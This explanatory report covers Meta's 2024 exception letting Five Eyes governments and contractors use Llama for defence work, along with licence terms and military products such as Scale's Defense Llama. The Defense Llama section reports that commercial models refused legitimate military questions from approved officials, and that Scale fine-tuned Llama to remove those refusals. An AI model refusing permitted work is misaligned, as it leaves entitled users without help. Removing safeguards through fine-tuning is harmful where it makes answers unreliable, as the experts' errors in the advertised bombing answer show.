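# Meta's Extension of Llama National-Security Access to the Five Eyes Governments

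## What did Meta announce, and how were the Five Eyes allies included?

On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that US government agencies and their contractors could use its Llama AI models for defence and national-security work. This was an exception to Meta's terms for Llama, which forbid military use. A Meta spokesperson confirmed to reporters that the exception also covered similar agencies and contractors in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Those four countries and the United States make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership.

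### Llama and open weights

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large bodies of text and then generate text in reply to a prompt. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, or parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on servers that they or their cloud partners control, and customers send in queries. Llama has "open weights", meaning that Meta publishes them and anyone who accepts the licence can download them and run the model on their own machines. Meta calls Llama "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of that term, has a stricter standard. Meyer (2024) pointed out in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that Llama doesn't meet this standard because Meta does not disclose the training data and restricts what people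 may do with the model.

Someone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples so that it handles a particular subject or task better. This is a large part of the appeal for governments that handle secret information. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, later wrote in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) that an agency can fine-tune Llama on its own sensitive data, host it at various levels of classification and run it on devices in the field, all without passing that data through an outside AI provider. The same arrangement leaves Meta with little means of policing anyone who downloads the weights and ignores the terms.

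### The earnings call and ChatBIT

The first public hint came on 30 October 2024. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was now also working with public bodies on the adoption of Llama "across the US government". He made the remark while arguing that Meta's own products improve in quality and efficiency as more people outside the company adopt Llama and it comes closer to being the industry standard. He mentioned neither defence nor any other country's government in that passage.

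Two days later, on 1 November, Reuters reported that researchers with ties to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had already adapted Llama without asking. Pomfret and Pang, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, described a June 2024 paper about a model called ChatBIT, intended for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Four of the six authors of that paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), worked at two civilian universities, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. "Open-source intelligence" in the title means intelligence drawn from public material and doesn't refer to open-source software.

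Published accounts disagree about which Llama the team used, but it was almost certainly the original 13-billion-parameter model, some sixteen months old when the ChatBIT paper appeared. Zhang and colleagues name their base model as "LLaMA-13B", with the capitals that Meta used for the first generation. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, also names "Llama 13B". Pomfret and Pang named "Llama 2 13B" and dated its release to February 2023. These cannot both be right, because Meta released the first Llama that February and Llama 2 in July. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, still gave the model as "Llama-2-13b" in July 2025. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation,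 called the model "based on Llama 2", but traced it to Meta's paper of February 2023 and gave its training corpus as one trillion tokens (fragments of words), both of which fit the first generation.

Zhang and colleagues collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and fine-tuned the model on them. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that this was "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens that go into most such models. That comparison conflates fine-tuning with a model's original training, which is where the trillions of tokens are used. Meta had already carried out and paid for that training, and fine-tuning is attractive because it needs so much less data.

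The results are a better reason for doubt. Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had also built on Llama-13B. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which score how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. ChatBIT scored about 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. A model fine-tuned on military dialogues should match the phrasing of military answers more closely than a general chatbot does, and a closer match is weak evidence of better intelligence work. Pomfret and Pang also wrote that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung's account shows that this figure came from a 2023 claim about Vicuna.

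Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or computing power. The researchers had not said whether the model had entered service, and neither they, their institutions nor China's Defence Ministry answered questions. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of Meta's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meyer quoted a further statement in which Meta called the alleged role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in overtaking the United States and Chinese companies were releasing their own open models.

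Meta's description of the model as "outdated" was fair, but "single" was not, because Pomfret and Pang had also found a paper in which two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aerospace and defence group, used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming. Cheung reported that their method raised the reward scores for jamming by roughly 25 to 31 per cent in a simulation. Later evidence partly supports Meta's wider point. Haver judged in June 2025 that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on a mixture of foreign and Chinese models, including Meta's, and that the PLA had very likely been quick to adopt models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025.

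The story still reflected badly on Meta in Washington. The House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party said on X that it had taken note. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, cited Llama when arguing for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that would extend export controls to keep American AI from reaching China.

### The announcement and the four allies

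Meta made the announcement the following Monday, the day before the US presidential election, in a blog post by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister. In the post, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg wrote that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies, "including those that are working on defense and national security applications", and to private companies supporting them. He named fourteen companies as partners.

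Meta's press office, rather than Clegg, disclosed the extension to the other Five Eyes countries. Clegg wrote that Meta wanted to support the safety and prosperity of America "and of its closest allies too", but he named none of the four countries and offered their governments nothing specific. Bloomberg reported that a spokesperson had confirmed that Meta was making Llama available to similar agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand; the full story appears in NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024). The New York Times, in a report that Deccan Herald republished, attributed the same information to a spokesperson and credited Bloomberg with reporting it first. A company representative told the trade publication Mobile World Live that Meta had included the four countries "to bolster shared security", that the permission covered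 every Llama model, and that Meta would consider US government requests to admit other countries.

The dates make it very unlikely that the allies joined afterwards, as some later summaries might suggest. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) is timestamped 5 pm UTC on 4 November, the day of Clegg's post, and the text that NDTV ran on 5 November already includes the spokesperson's confirmation. The earliest known Meta publication to name the four governments is Kaplan's statement from September 2025, when Meta was widening the exception to further allies. Kaplan wrote that the four governments and their private-sector partners had had access "since late last year".

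Bloomberg also noted that Israel, the closest US ally in the Middle East, was not on the list. Meta gave no public reason for its choice of countries. The Five Eyes governments already exchange classified material, which may explain the choice, but that is an inference from the list.

### Clegg's argument for an American standard

Clegg spent most of his post arguing about whose AI the world will build on. He first argued that language models can help governments with logistics and planning, tracking terrorist financing, and cyber defence because they can process large amounts of data. He added that open-source software had for decades helped the United States build its armed forces and, with its allies, set global standards for new technology.

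Clegg expected that as open models improved and spread, one global open standard would emerge, as happened with Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and with Android on phones. He thought this would happen "whether the United States engages or not", and that the standard would become embedded in infrastructure, manufacturing, finance and online commerce. He said China and other competitors understood this and were investing heavily in their own open models. He argued that America and the wider democratic world therefore had an interest in seeing American models prevail, because the standard should rest on openness, transparency and accountability. He added that responsible public-sector uses of Llama would "help establish U.S. open source standards in the global race for AI leadership".

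The forecast about China was sound but limited, and DeepSeek's rise within months showed that Chinese open models could compete. The last step of Clegg's argument is the weakest. Linux and Android became standards because many companies and developers built on them in public, where others could see the results and copy them. An intelligence agency that fine-tunes Llama on a classified network contributes little that others can see or copy. Its endorsement may reassure other buyers, and contractors who learn to work with Llama for one government may offer it to the next, but Clegg described neither effect. The standard he had in mind also came with a list of forbidden uses from which Meta could exempt the governments it chose, which weakens his case.

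### Meta's motives

Reporters suggested more immediate reasons. Bloomberg reported that Zuckerberg had opened Llama to gain more control over the next wave of technology, which would work only if Llama was used everywhere, and government adoption would help to spread it. Bloomberg added that the move could help Zuckerberg to build relationships with elected officials. He had reason to want them, because Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, had suggested he might try to jail Zuckerberg. Direct income from the Pentagon was probably less important. Hays (2024), in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies*, described AI developers looking to defence budgets for a return on their enormous spending, but Meta charges nothing for a Llama licence.

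Two people with knowledge of the company gave The New York Times a more specific motive. They said Meta's executives feared that the US government and others would regulate open-source AI harshly, and that the Reuters story had heightened this fear. This fits what Clegg wrote. A company worried that Congress will see open models as helping China has a strong reason to show that the same models help American soldiers and spies, and to argue that restricting them would give Chinese rivals the lead.

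It is less clear whether ChatBIT prompted the announcement. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* linked the two in its headline. Meyer, writing in Fortune, doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partnerships in a couple of days, though he thought the sort of reaction the Reuters story provoked was clearly part of the motive. The evidence supports his doubt about the timing. Zuckerberg had spoken of government adoption two days before Reuters published. In a release on the same day as Clegg's post, Lockheed Martin (2024) described Llama as already built into LMText Navigator, an in-house tool for processing large quantities of data. Reuters interviewed Meta before publishing, so the company knew of the story somewhat earlier than 1 November, but that does not explain why Lockheed Martin had already finished the engineering work.

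ChatBIT may still have influenced which day Meta chose and how much space Clegg gave to China. The signs of earlier preparation all concern the United States. It is not clear from these accounts when Meta decided to include the other four governments, or whether any of them had asked to be included.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta's rivals also turned towards defence work in 2024. On 10 January OpenAI dropped "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses but kept a ban on developing weapons, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed. By October it was courting the national-security establishment, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). Anthropic's approach was closer to Meta's. In June it announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that contractual exceptions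 would let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but it kept its bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. On 7 November, three days after Clegg's post, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, as Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported.

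## What did the exception allow, and does the ban on military use still stand?

Meta's ban on military use still stands. Meta kept the ban in Llama's published terms and gave chosen governments permission separately, whereas OpenAI opened the way to military customers by deleting words from its published policy. Meta repeated the ban in the terms for Llama 4 in April 2025, five months after the exception, and those terms contain no exemption for any government.

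### How the ban binds a user

Anyone who downloads Llama enters a contract, either by clicking a button or by using the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) allows free use worldwide but requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy, which the licence incorporates by reference. Breaching the policy therefore breaches the licence and allows Meta to terminate it, after which the user must delete the model.

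Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* groups its prohibitions under five headings. The second covers "activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals", and its first entry is the military-use clause, which begins "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The clause also bars use for anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the US State Department uses to control exports of weapons, military equipment and related technical data. The reference to ITAR widens the ban. A repair manual for a fighter jet's engine can count as controlled technical data, so an engineer who asks Llama to summarise one may break the policy.

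Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* suggests that Meta prohibits at least one other use under the same heading, the operation of critical infrastructure, whether or not the particular task is dangerous. In its example, an electricity company may not use Llama to help manage the grid for the city of Burlington, though infrastructure operators may use it for unrelated work. If Meta reads the military-use clause in the same way, an army may not use Llama to plan fuel deliveries, but an arms manufacturer may use it to write job advertisements. The FAQ contains no such guidance on military work, and a user might argue that the heading limits the list and that running an army's payroll endangers nobody.

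The policy also forbids users to "allow others to use" Llama for a prohibited purpose. A cloud company that hosted Llama for a defence ministry's military work would therefore breach its Llama licence, even if its own staff never used the model. An exception for government agencies alone would not have protected their suppliers, which is probably why Meta included contractors from the start.

### The clause from the first Llama to Llama 4

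Meta has barred military use since it released the first Llama in February 2023. The *LLaMA License Agreement* permitted only non-commercial research and ruled out use for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology", surveillance and biometric processing. Any breach ended the licence automatically, and Meta could also end it at any time by giving notice. The ChatBIT researchers probably broke this licence rather than the acceptable use policy that Meta cited to Reuters, but both prohibited military use.

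Meta allowed commercial use with Llama 2 in July 2023 and moved the ban into a separate policy. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps the wording about warfare, espionage and ITAR, and adds an entry on guns and illegal weapons. It no longer mentions surveillance, although it restricts the handling of people's private information. The military-use clause in the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* is the same apart from the model's name.

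Meta had made the clause slightly longer by the release of Llama 3.2. The *Use Policy* for that model also bars uses subject to two American statutes, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which makes that policy binding, is dated 25 September 2024, forty days before Nick Clegg announced the exception. Meta could have written the exception into its terms for Llama 4 in April 2025, but it reissued the longer clause unchanged.

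### A permission outside the published terms

Meta's FAQ contains the closest thing to a public procedure for seeking an exception. In it, Meta invites researchers, government agencies, "government partners" and others whose plans the licence or policy currently prohibits to send a detailed request, and promises to consider each "on a case-by-case basis". The invitation isn't limited to the Five Eyes or any other group of countries. Meta gives no criteria for a decision, no deadline and no list of requests it has granted.

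It is unclear whether an agency in a country that Meta has already named must use this route. Clegg and Joel Kaplan wrote of making Llama "available", which suggests a standing permission. A contractor accused of a breach could reasonably point to those statements, and Meta would find it awkward to deny them. That argument would have been harder to make under the first Llama's licence, because changes to it were binding only if both sides signed. The Llama 4 licence has no such requirement, but a cautious contractor would still want Meta's permission in writing.

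The announcements define the eligible agencies and contractors only in broad terms. For the four allies, Kaplan described access "for national security use cases", and neither he nor Clegg limited the permission to particular ministries, tasks or classification levels.

Bloomberg also reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Meta would have no say in how US agencies or their partners used Llama. This is partly because Llama's weights are open. Meta explains in the FAQ that once someone has downloaded the model, the company can't see what goes in or comes out unless the user shares it. An audit would therefore need the agency's cooperation, and Meta has not said that it asked for any.

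Meta has published no agreement with any of the five governments and may not have signed any. It has given no end date for the exception and has not said whether the exception can be withdrawn. The ordinary Llama 4 licence lets Meta terminate only for a breach. But if Meta withdrew the exception, military use would presumably become a breach again, and Meta could then terminate the licence of any agency that continued it. A government that had built a classified system on Llama would want protection against that, and may have obtained some privately.

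Meta has not explained which prohibitions it lifted or, unlike Anthropic, specified which remained in place. The entry after the military-use clause in the Llama 4 policy bars "Guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)". The words in brackets could cover the development of any weapon, or only of guns and illegal weapons. If they cover only guns and illegal weapons, a lawful missile programme falls under the military-use clause alone, and the exception may well permit it. If they cover any weapon, the programme would need a second waiver, which Meta has never announced. The policy's bans on malicious code and disinformation raise a similar problem for agencies that conduct offensive cyber operations or psychological warfare.

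### International law and the Political Declaration

The only standard Meta mentioned was international law. Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security had a responsibility to do so "ethically, responsibly, and in accordance with relevant international law", and Kaplan repeated the sentence in 2025. Both referred to principles that the United States and many allies had accepted in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The sentence places responsibility on governments but does not make compliance a condition of using Llama, and Meta described no consequence for a government that fell short.

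The United States drafted the Declaration and presented it in The Hague in February 2023. The text, reproduced in the AI law and policy database AGORA as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), contains ten measures, including legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, rigorous testing, user training and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who had helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks explained in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that it is not legally binding and adds nothing to states' obligations under international law. They also explained that it covers far more than weapons, including payroll systems and the collection and fusion of intelligence, so most plausible government uses of Llama fall within it.

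All five governments had endorsed the Declaration before Meta announced the exception. The South China Morning Post listed Australia, Britain and Canada among the endorsing countries in November 2023. New Zealand followed in early 2024, according to its foreign ministry's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. New Zealand regards such voluntary initiatives as interim steps toward binding rules for autonomous weapons, which is a more demanding position than Meta's.

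One of the ten measures Meta appealed to is hard to meet in full with Llama. Under this measure, states should ensure that the "methodologies, data sources, design procedures, and documentation" behind a military AI system are open to audit by their own defence personnel. An agency can examine its fine-tuning data and test the finished system, but it can't audit the undisclosed data behind the underlying model unless Meta shares it privately. Most large language models on the market would present the same difficulty.

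### An Australian contractor and Llama 4

Suppose a company in Canberra wants to use Llama 4 to sort and summarise intercepted messages for an Australian intelligence agency. Under the public licence, the company can download the model for free but can't use it for this job, because the work is espionage in the ordinary sense and the company would also be allowing the agency to use Llama for a prohibited purpose.

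The exception very probably removes that obstacle. Meta's spokesperson included Australian agencies and contractors in the exception in November 2024. Llama 4 did not exist then, but Kaplan confirmed Australia's access five months after its release and didn't distinguish between versions. The company doesn't appear to need to be on Meta's list of partners, since Kaplan's own list ended with "and others". But it does seem to need a government customer. If it built the tool before it had a customer, or offered it to a bank or to a government that Meta had not named, the announcements would give it little protection.

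Several of the ordinary terms would still apply unless Meta waived them. The policy allows the company to process private information about individuals only if it has the legal right to do so, which would depend on the agency's powers under Australian law. The licence requires the company to give the agency a copy of the agreement and to display "Built with Llama" prominently, for example in the tool's interface or documentation. The company must also cover Meta's losses if a third party brings a claim over the company's use of the model. California courts would hear any dispute.

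Meta can waive its own contractual ban on handling ITAR material, but it can't waive the regulations themselves, which are US law. If the agency's files contained American weapons data, the company would still need whatever authorisation ITAR requires.

The company should therefore write to Meta before it starts and ask whether the exception applies automatically or only after approval, and whether it extends to subcontractors. It should also ask which policy entries Meta has lifted, and what would happen to a working system if Meta changed its mind. Meta has not answered any of these questions publicly.

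### The widening of September 2025

In September 2025 Meta extended the permission to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Kaplan described this as a "step-by-step approach" and wrote that Meta would consider more countries "in consultation with the US government". Ten months earlier the company had spoken of considering requests from Washington. Under either wording, the US government has a part in deciding which foreign armed forces may use a commercial product, but Meta has not explained whether Washington can veto a country or only advise.

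The European additions conflict with another part of the Llama 4 policy. Meta does not license multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. Both models Meta released as Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal. A French, German or Italian defence company therefore has no right under the public terms to build on Llama 4 for any purpose, civilian or military. The restriction does not affect the original five countries, since Britain had already left the EU.

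European governments still have ways to use the model. The restriction exempts end users of products that contain Llama, and Meta confirms in the FAQ that companies based outside the EU may sell such products to customers inside it. The German defence ministry could therefore buy a Llama 4 tool from an American contractor. It might even be able to work with the weights directly, because the restriction mentions individuals and companies, and a ministry is neither. A German contractor would have to use an older text-only Llama or get a second waiver from Meta. Kaplan did not mention the restriction. Unless Meta has lifted it privately, the extension gives American suppliers an advantage over European ones in Europe's defence market.

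### Muse Glimmer and the Apache licence

Meta changed its approach to licensing with its new Muse models, which it at first kept closed. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* described the August 2026 release of Muse Glimmer as a return to open models. Meta trained Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on the outputs of its larger Muse Spark. Glimmer can run on a single computer without a network connection, which suits agencies that keep their data on isolated systems.

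Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the release date as 10 August and the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that Meta did not write. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, so it does not ban military work. Together AI's *Muse Glimmer*, a page from a company that hosts the model, calls this licence Meta's most permissive open-source licence to date. The licence allows any government or contractor, including China's armed forces, to use Glimmer for defence without asking Meta, although export-control and sanctions laws still apply.

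Glimmer probably has no separate use policy, but this is not certain. In the model's documentation, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta places every released file under Apache 2.0 and describes only uses that break the law or the Apache licence as out of scope. The document also refers readers to "Our Usage Policy", but has an empty placeholder where the link should be. This may be left over from a template. Even if Meta has such a policy, it would probably be only advisory, because Apache 2.0 does not incorporate one the way the Llama licence does.

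Meta does not use Apache 2.0 for all its open models. On 15 October 2026 it released the weights of a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters, under its own Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, but does not discuss military use.

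Llama's own terms are unchanged. Meta still posts the Llama 3 policy, including the ban on military use, on its developer site, which now also lists Muse Glimmer. The company in Canberra could use Glimmer for its intelligence work under the public licence alone, but it would still need Meta's permission to use Llama 4 for the same work.

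## Who supplied Llama to governments, and how was it used?

Meta relied on contractors to bring Llama to governments. In November 2024, Clegg named fourteen companies that were doing this for US agencies, and in September 2025, when Meta extended access to more allies, Kaplan named nineteen. Meta does not appear to have published a list for Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. The table sorts the companies by their main role, though some, such as IBM, would fit more than one row.

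| Role | November 2024, for US agencies | September 2025, for the newly added allies |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and hosting | Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Data platforms | Databricks, Snowflake | Databricks, Snowflake |
| Consultancies and integrators | Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen, Deloitte, Leidos | Accenture, Booz Allen |
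| Defence manufacturers | Anduril, Lockheed Martin | Anduril, Lockheed Martin |
| Defence and government software | Palantir, Scale AI | Ask Sage, C3 AI, Cyberspatial, EdgeRunner AI, Palantir, Scale AI |
| Other | None | AMD (chips), Circus (robotics) |

Twelve companies appear on both lists, counting Accenture and its US government subsidiary as one. Deloitte and Leidos appear only on the first, and Kaplan did not explain why. Most of the seven newcomers sell software or cloud services. Kaplan wrote that the companies he listed would bring Llama to "these US allies", which most naturally means the countries and institutions he had just added. Some of these companies may well have supplied the original four allies too, but neither list is evidence that they did.

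Clegg described work by only seven of the fourteen companies he named. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft were hosting Llama on secure clouds for sensitive data. IBM was supplying it through watsonx, its AI platform, to national-security agencies that manage their own data centres and clouds. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Lockheed Martin used it to generate code, analyse data and improve business processes. Deloitte's work was civilian, in fields such as education and energy.

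Clegg didn't name any agency buying these products, and contractors used some of them internally. Lockheed Martin had built Llama into a text tool that it reported had more than 40,000 users, all of them its own employees in the United States.

### Why a free model needs suppliers

Llama's weights are free, but an agency needs powerful computers to run them. Britain's Department for Business and Trade, a civilian department, explained in *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025) that some of its teams had been running open models on ordinary processors. Llama and its French rival Mistral need graphics processors (GPUs) because they require far more memory and speed. The department was therefore setting up such models on machines rented through an Amazon service, inside a private network isolated from the public internet, an arrangement it called "self-hosted".

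An intelligence agency needs the same hardware on a network that its security officials have approved for classified information. Few software companies have a product running on such networks, and those that do have a large advantage. Scale was one of them before Meta announced the exception. It said in 2023 that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was using Scale's language-model system on a classified network.

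Contractors also sell fine-tuning, although a capable army can do it alone. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024), Ruiz and Sell, two researchers at the US Army's Research and Analysis Center, described their own attempt. During a large Army experiment in 2022, the center had used a small open model to summarise documents on classified networks, but the model struggled with Army jargon. The center then collected more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications and fine-tuned three generations of a model named TRACLM on them. The second generation used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its two training stages took eight hours in total on eight GPUs at the Naval Postgraduate School.

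Ruiz and Sell's paper appeared in October 2024, the month before Clegg's post. So the US Army, like the Chinese researchers behind ChatBIT, had adapted Llama while the published terms barred military use. Meta may have given the Army permission privately, but it had not announced any. The Army team later switched from Llama to a newer model from Mistral for its third model. Its second model had handled follow-up questions badly, but the researchers blamed their training examples rather than Llama.

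Suppliers also make buying easier. In *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, Harris (2026), who heads Scale's defence business, described the company's agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Under the agreement, any part of the department can send money to a central contracting authority and start a project with Scale at pre-negotiated prices, without a new competition, and the AI office pays some of the cost. A unit without the staff to install and maintain a free model can often get money for a product more easily than it can hire engineers.

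### Defense Llama

The best-documented military product built on Llama is Defense Llama, which Scale announced on the same day as Clegg's post. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the company fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies meant to match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. Scale offered the model only through Donovan, its software platform for defence and intelligence users, and only in "controlled U.S. government environments". Scale suggested that planners, among others, could use it to work out how an adversary might attack an American base and how to prepare for it.

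In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, said Scale built Defense Llama because companies train their commercial models to decline many questions about warfare. Those refusals make sense for the general public, but they continued after Scale installed the models on classified networks for approved officials. Tadross said that an officer who asks for help in an exercise and reads "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will slam the laptop closed.

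Scale first fine-tuned the model on questions and answers so that it would answer military questions that ordinary models decline. It then used human feedback to change the model's tone. Reviewers supplied answers they would have preferred, following the style guides that US intelligence agencies use for written reports. DefenseScoop wrote that Scale had worked on the model "over the last year", but Meta released Llama 3 only in April 2024, so part of that year must have gone into earlier models or preparing the data.

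Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama beside another company's model, which DefenseScoop did not name. He asked both models which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure near a civilian facility with the least collateral damage. The other model apologised and declined to answer. Defense Llama gave a long answer that listed factors to weigh, including the hardness of the target and its distance from civilians. When he asked what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, the other model refused again, and Defense Llama produced several paragraphs on missiles, cyber operations, terrorist groups and naval forces.

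The demonstration was good evidence that Scale had reduced the refusals but poor evidence of accuracy, because Scale chose the questions and only Tadross vouched for an answer. He also said that some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region or field, already had access. He would not identify the units or the networks, and his comments don't establish whether those users relied on Defense Llama for real operations or were trying it out.

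### The advertised bombing answer

Scale's website showed an image of a similar exchange, in which a user asks which JDAMs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. A JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. The answer recommends three guided bombs weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds. The Intercept asked weapons and targeting specialists to assess the exchange.

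Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb-disposal technician, found factual errors in the answer. It gave the wrong designation for a warhead and wrongly implied that the United States has a 500-pound penetrating bomb. Ball also objected to the question, because asking for a JDAM and for the building's destruction rules out the weapons that forces generally use to limit collateral damage. He called advice "worthless" if it is based only on knowing that the building is concrete. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, thought the answer would be most dangerous for an analyst without munitions training, who would be less likely to notice the technical errors.

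Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that the choice of bomb is only one of many factors in protecting civilians and that a team of experts normally makes the decision. He was certain that no American targeting unit was using a language model like this to choose weapons, but he had left the service and could not have seen what every unit was doing on classified networks. Scale did not answer when The Intercept asked whether military customers used the product as the advertisement showed. Meta declined to comment.

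Heather Horniak, a spokesperson for Scale, replied that the image came from a "hypothetical website example" and did not represent the deployed model's output. It was meant only to show that a customised model can respond to military questions. Scale later added a caption reading "for demo purposes only".

The reply is partly persuasive. The Intercept's experts judged only a picture in an advertisement, and nobody outside the government and its contractors has published a test of the product itself. The live answer that DefenseScoop described also covered the target's hardness and the distance to civilians, which were among the things the experts had found missing from the advertised answer. But Scale chose that example to sell the product while promising "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses". Whether someone at Scale or a model wrote the faulty answer, no specialist checked it,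 which is not reassuring for a tool meant for people who plan attacks.

### Meta's stake in Scale and the $500 million agreement

Meta, already Scale's supplier, acquired 49 per cent of the company in 2025, according to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency. Scale's next large Pentagon deal was announced on 6 May 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) described it as a contract to help the Pentagon sift data and make decisions. The $500 million deal replaced a $100 million limit set in September 2025, which Tadross said the Pentagon had been pushing against.

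The department may order up to $500 million under the agreement, but it may order much less. The agreement also covers far more than language models. Harris listed data labelling and computer vision for drones and other autonomous systems, a platform for building generative AI tools, and Donovan, but mentioned neither Llama nor Defense Llama. Defense Llama was available on the Donovan platform in 2024, so some of the money could pay for a Llama-based tool, but there is no public confirmation that it does. Meta's stake in Scale gives it a financial interest in these sales whichever model Scale uses.

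### SOFChat, EdgeRunner and flight simulators

In September 2025, Meta described several other American uses. The largest was SOFChat, a generative AI platform that Legion Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up formerly named Yurts, built for US Special Operations Command. Meta wrote that SOFChat let special operations forces produce intelligence reports "18 times faster" and process video footage "nine times quicker", but did not explain how it arrived at either figure.

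Legion Intelligence had published the same two figures in July, also without explaining how it measured them. Its announcement credited them to SOFChat as a whole and did not mention Llama. SOFChat also connects to Palantir software, the alert service Dataminr and Microsoft Office. Legion separately told Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, that it had worked with the command to integrate open models "such as Meta's Llama". It is unknown how much of the gain came from Llama, what the command compared SOFChat with, or whether the reported time includes an analyst checking the result. If it does not, checking and correction could remove much of the time saved.

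Meta's second example was EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes models that run on laptops and other devices without a network connection. Meta said EdgeRunner's Llama-based model could help service members find safe places to land an aircraft, translate languages and calculate food and water needs. Running the model on the device matters to soldiers because an enemy can jam a connection or destroy a data centre.

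EdgeRunner soon had a military model that did not use Llama. In October 2025, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues reported in *EdgeRunner 20B* that they had fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on four military tests at three settings each. EdgeRunner's model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two, and the other seven showed no significant difference. The company wrote the tests and keeps them secret, and some were too small to detect a sizeable difference between the models. A modified Llama 3.3 graded the answers.

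EdgeRunner has since become a larger supplier. Defense One (2026) reported that the company was working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships, and with Lockheed Martin and the Army on a new command system. In August 2026 EdgeRunner announced a model made with the Army's AI centre but did not name the base model (Intelligence Community News, *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*). EdgeRunner's place on Meta's 2025 list is therefore weak evidence that its military customers use Llama today. A company that fine-tunes open models can change the base model whenever a better one appears, as the Army researchers did.

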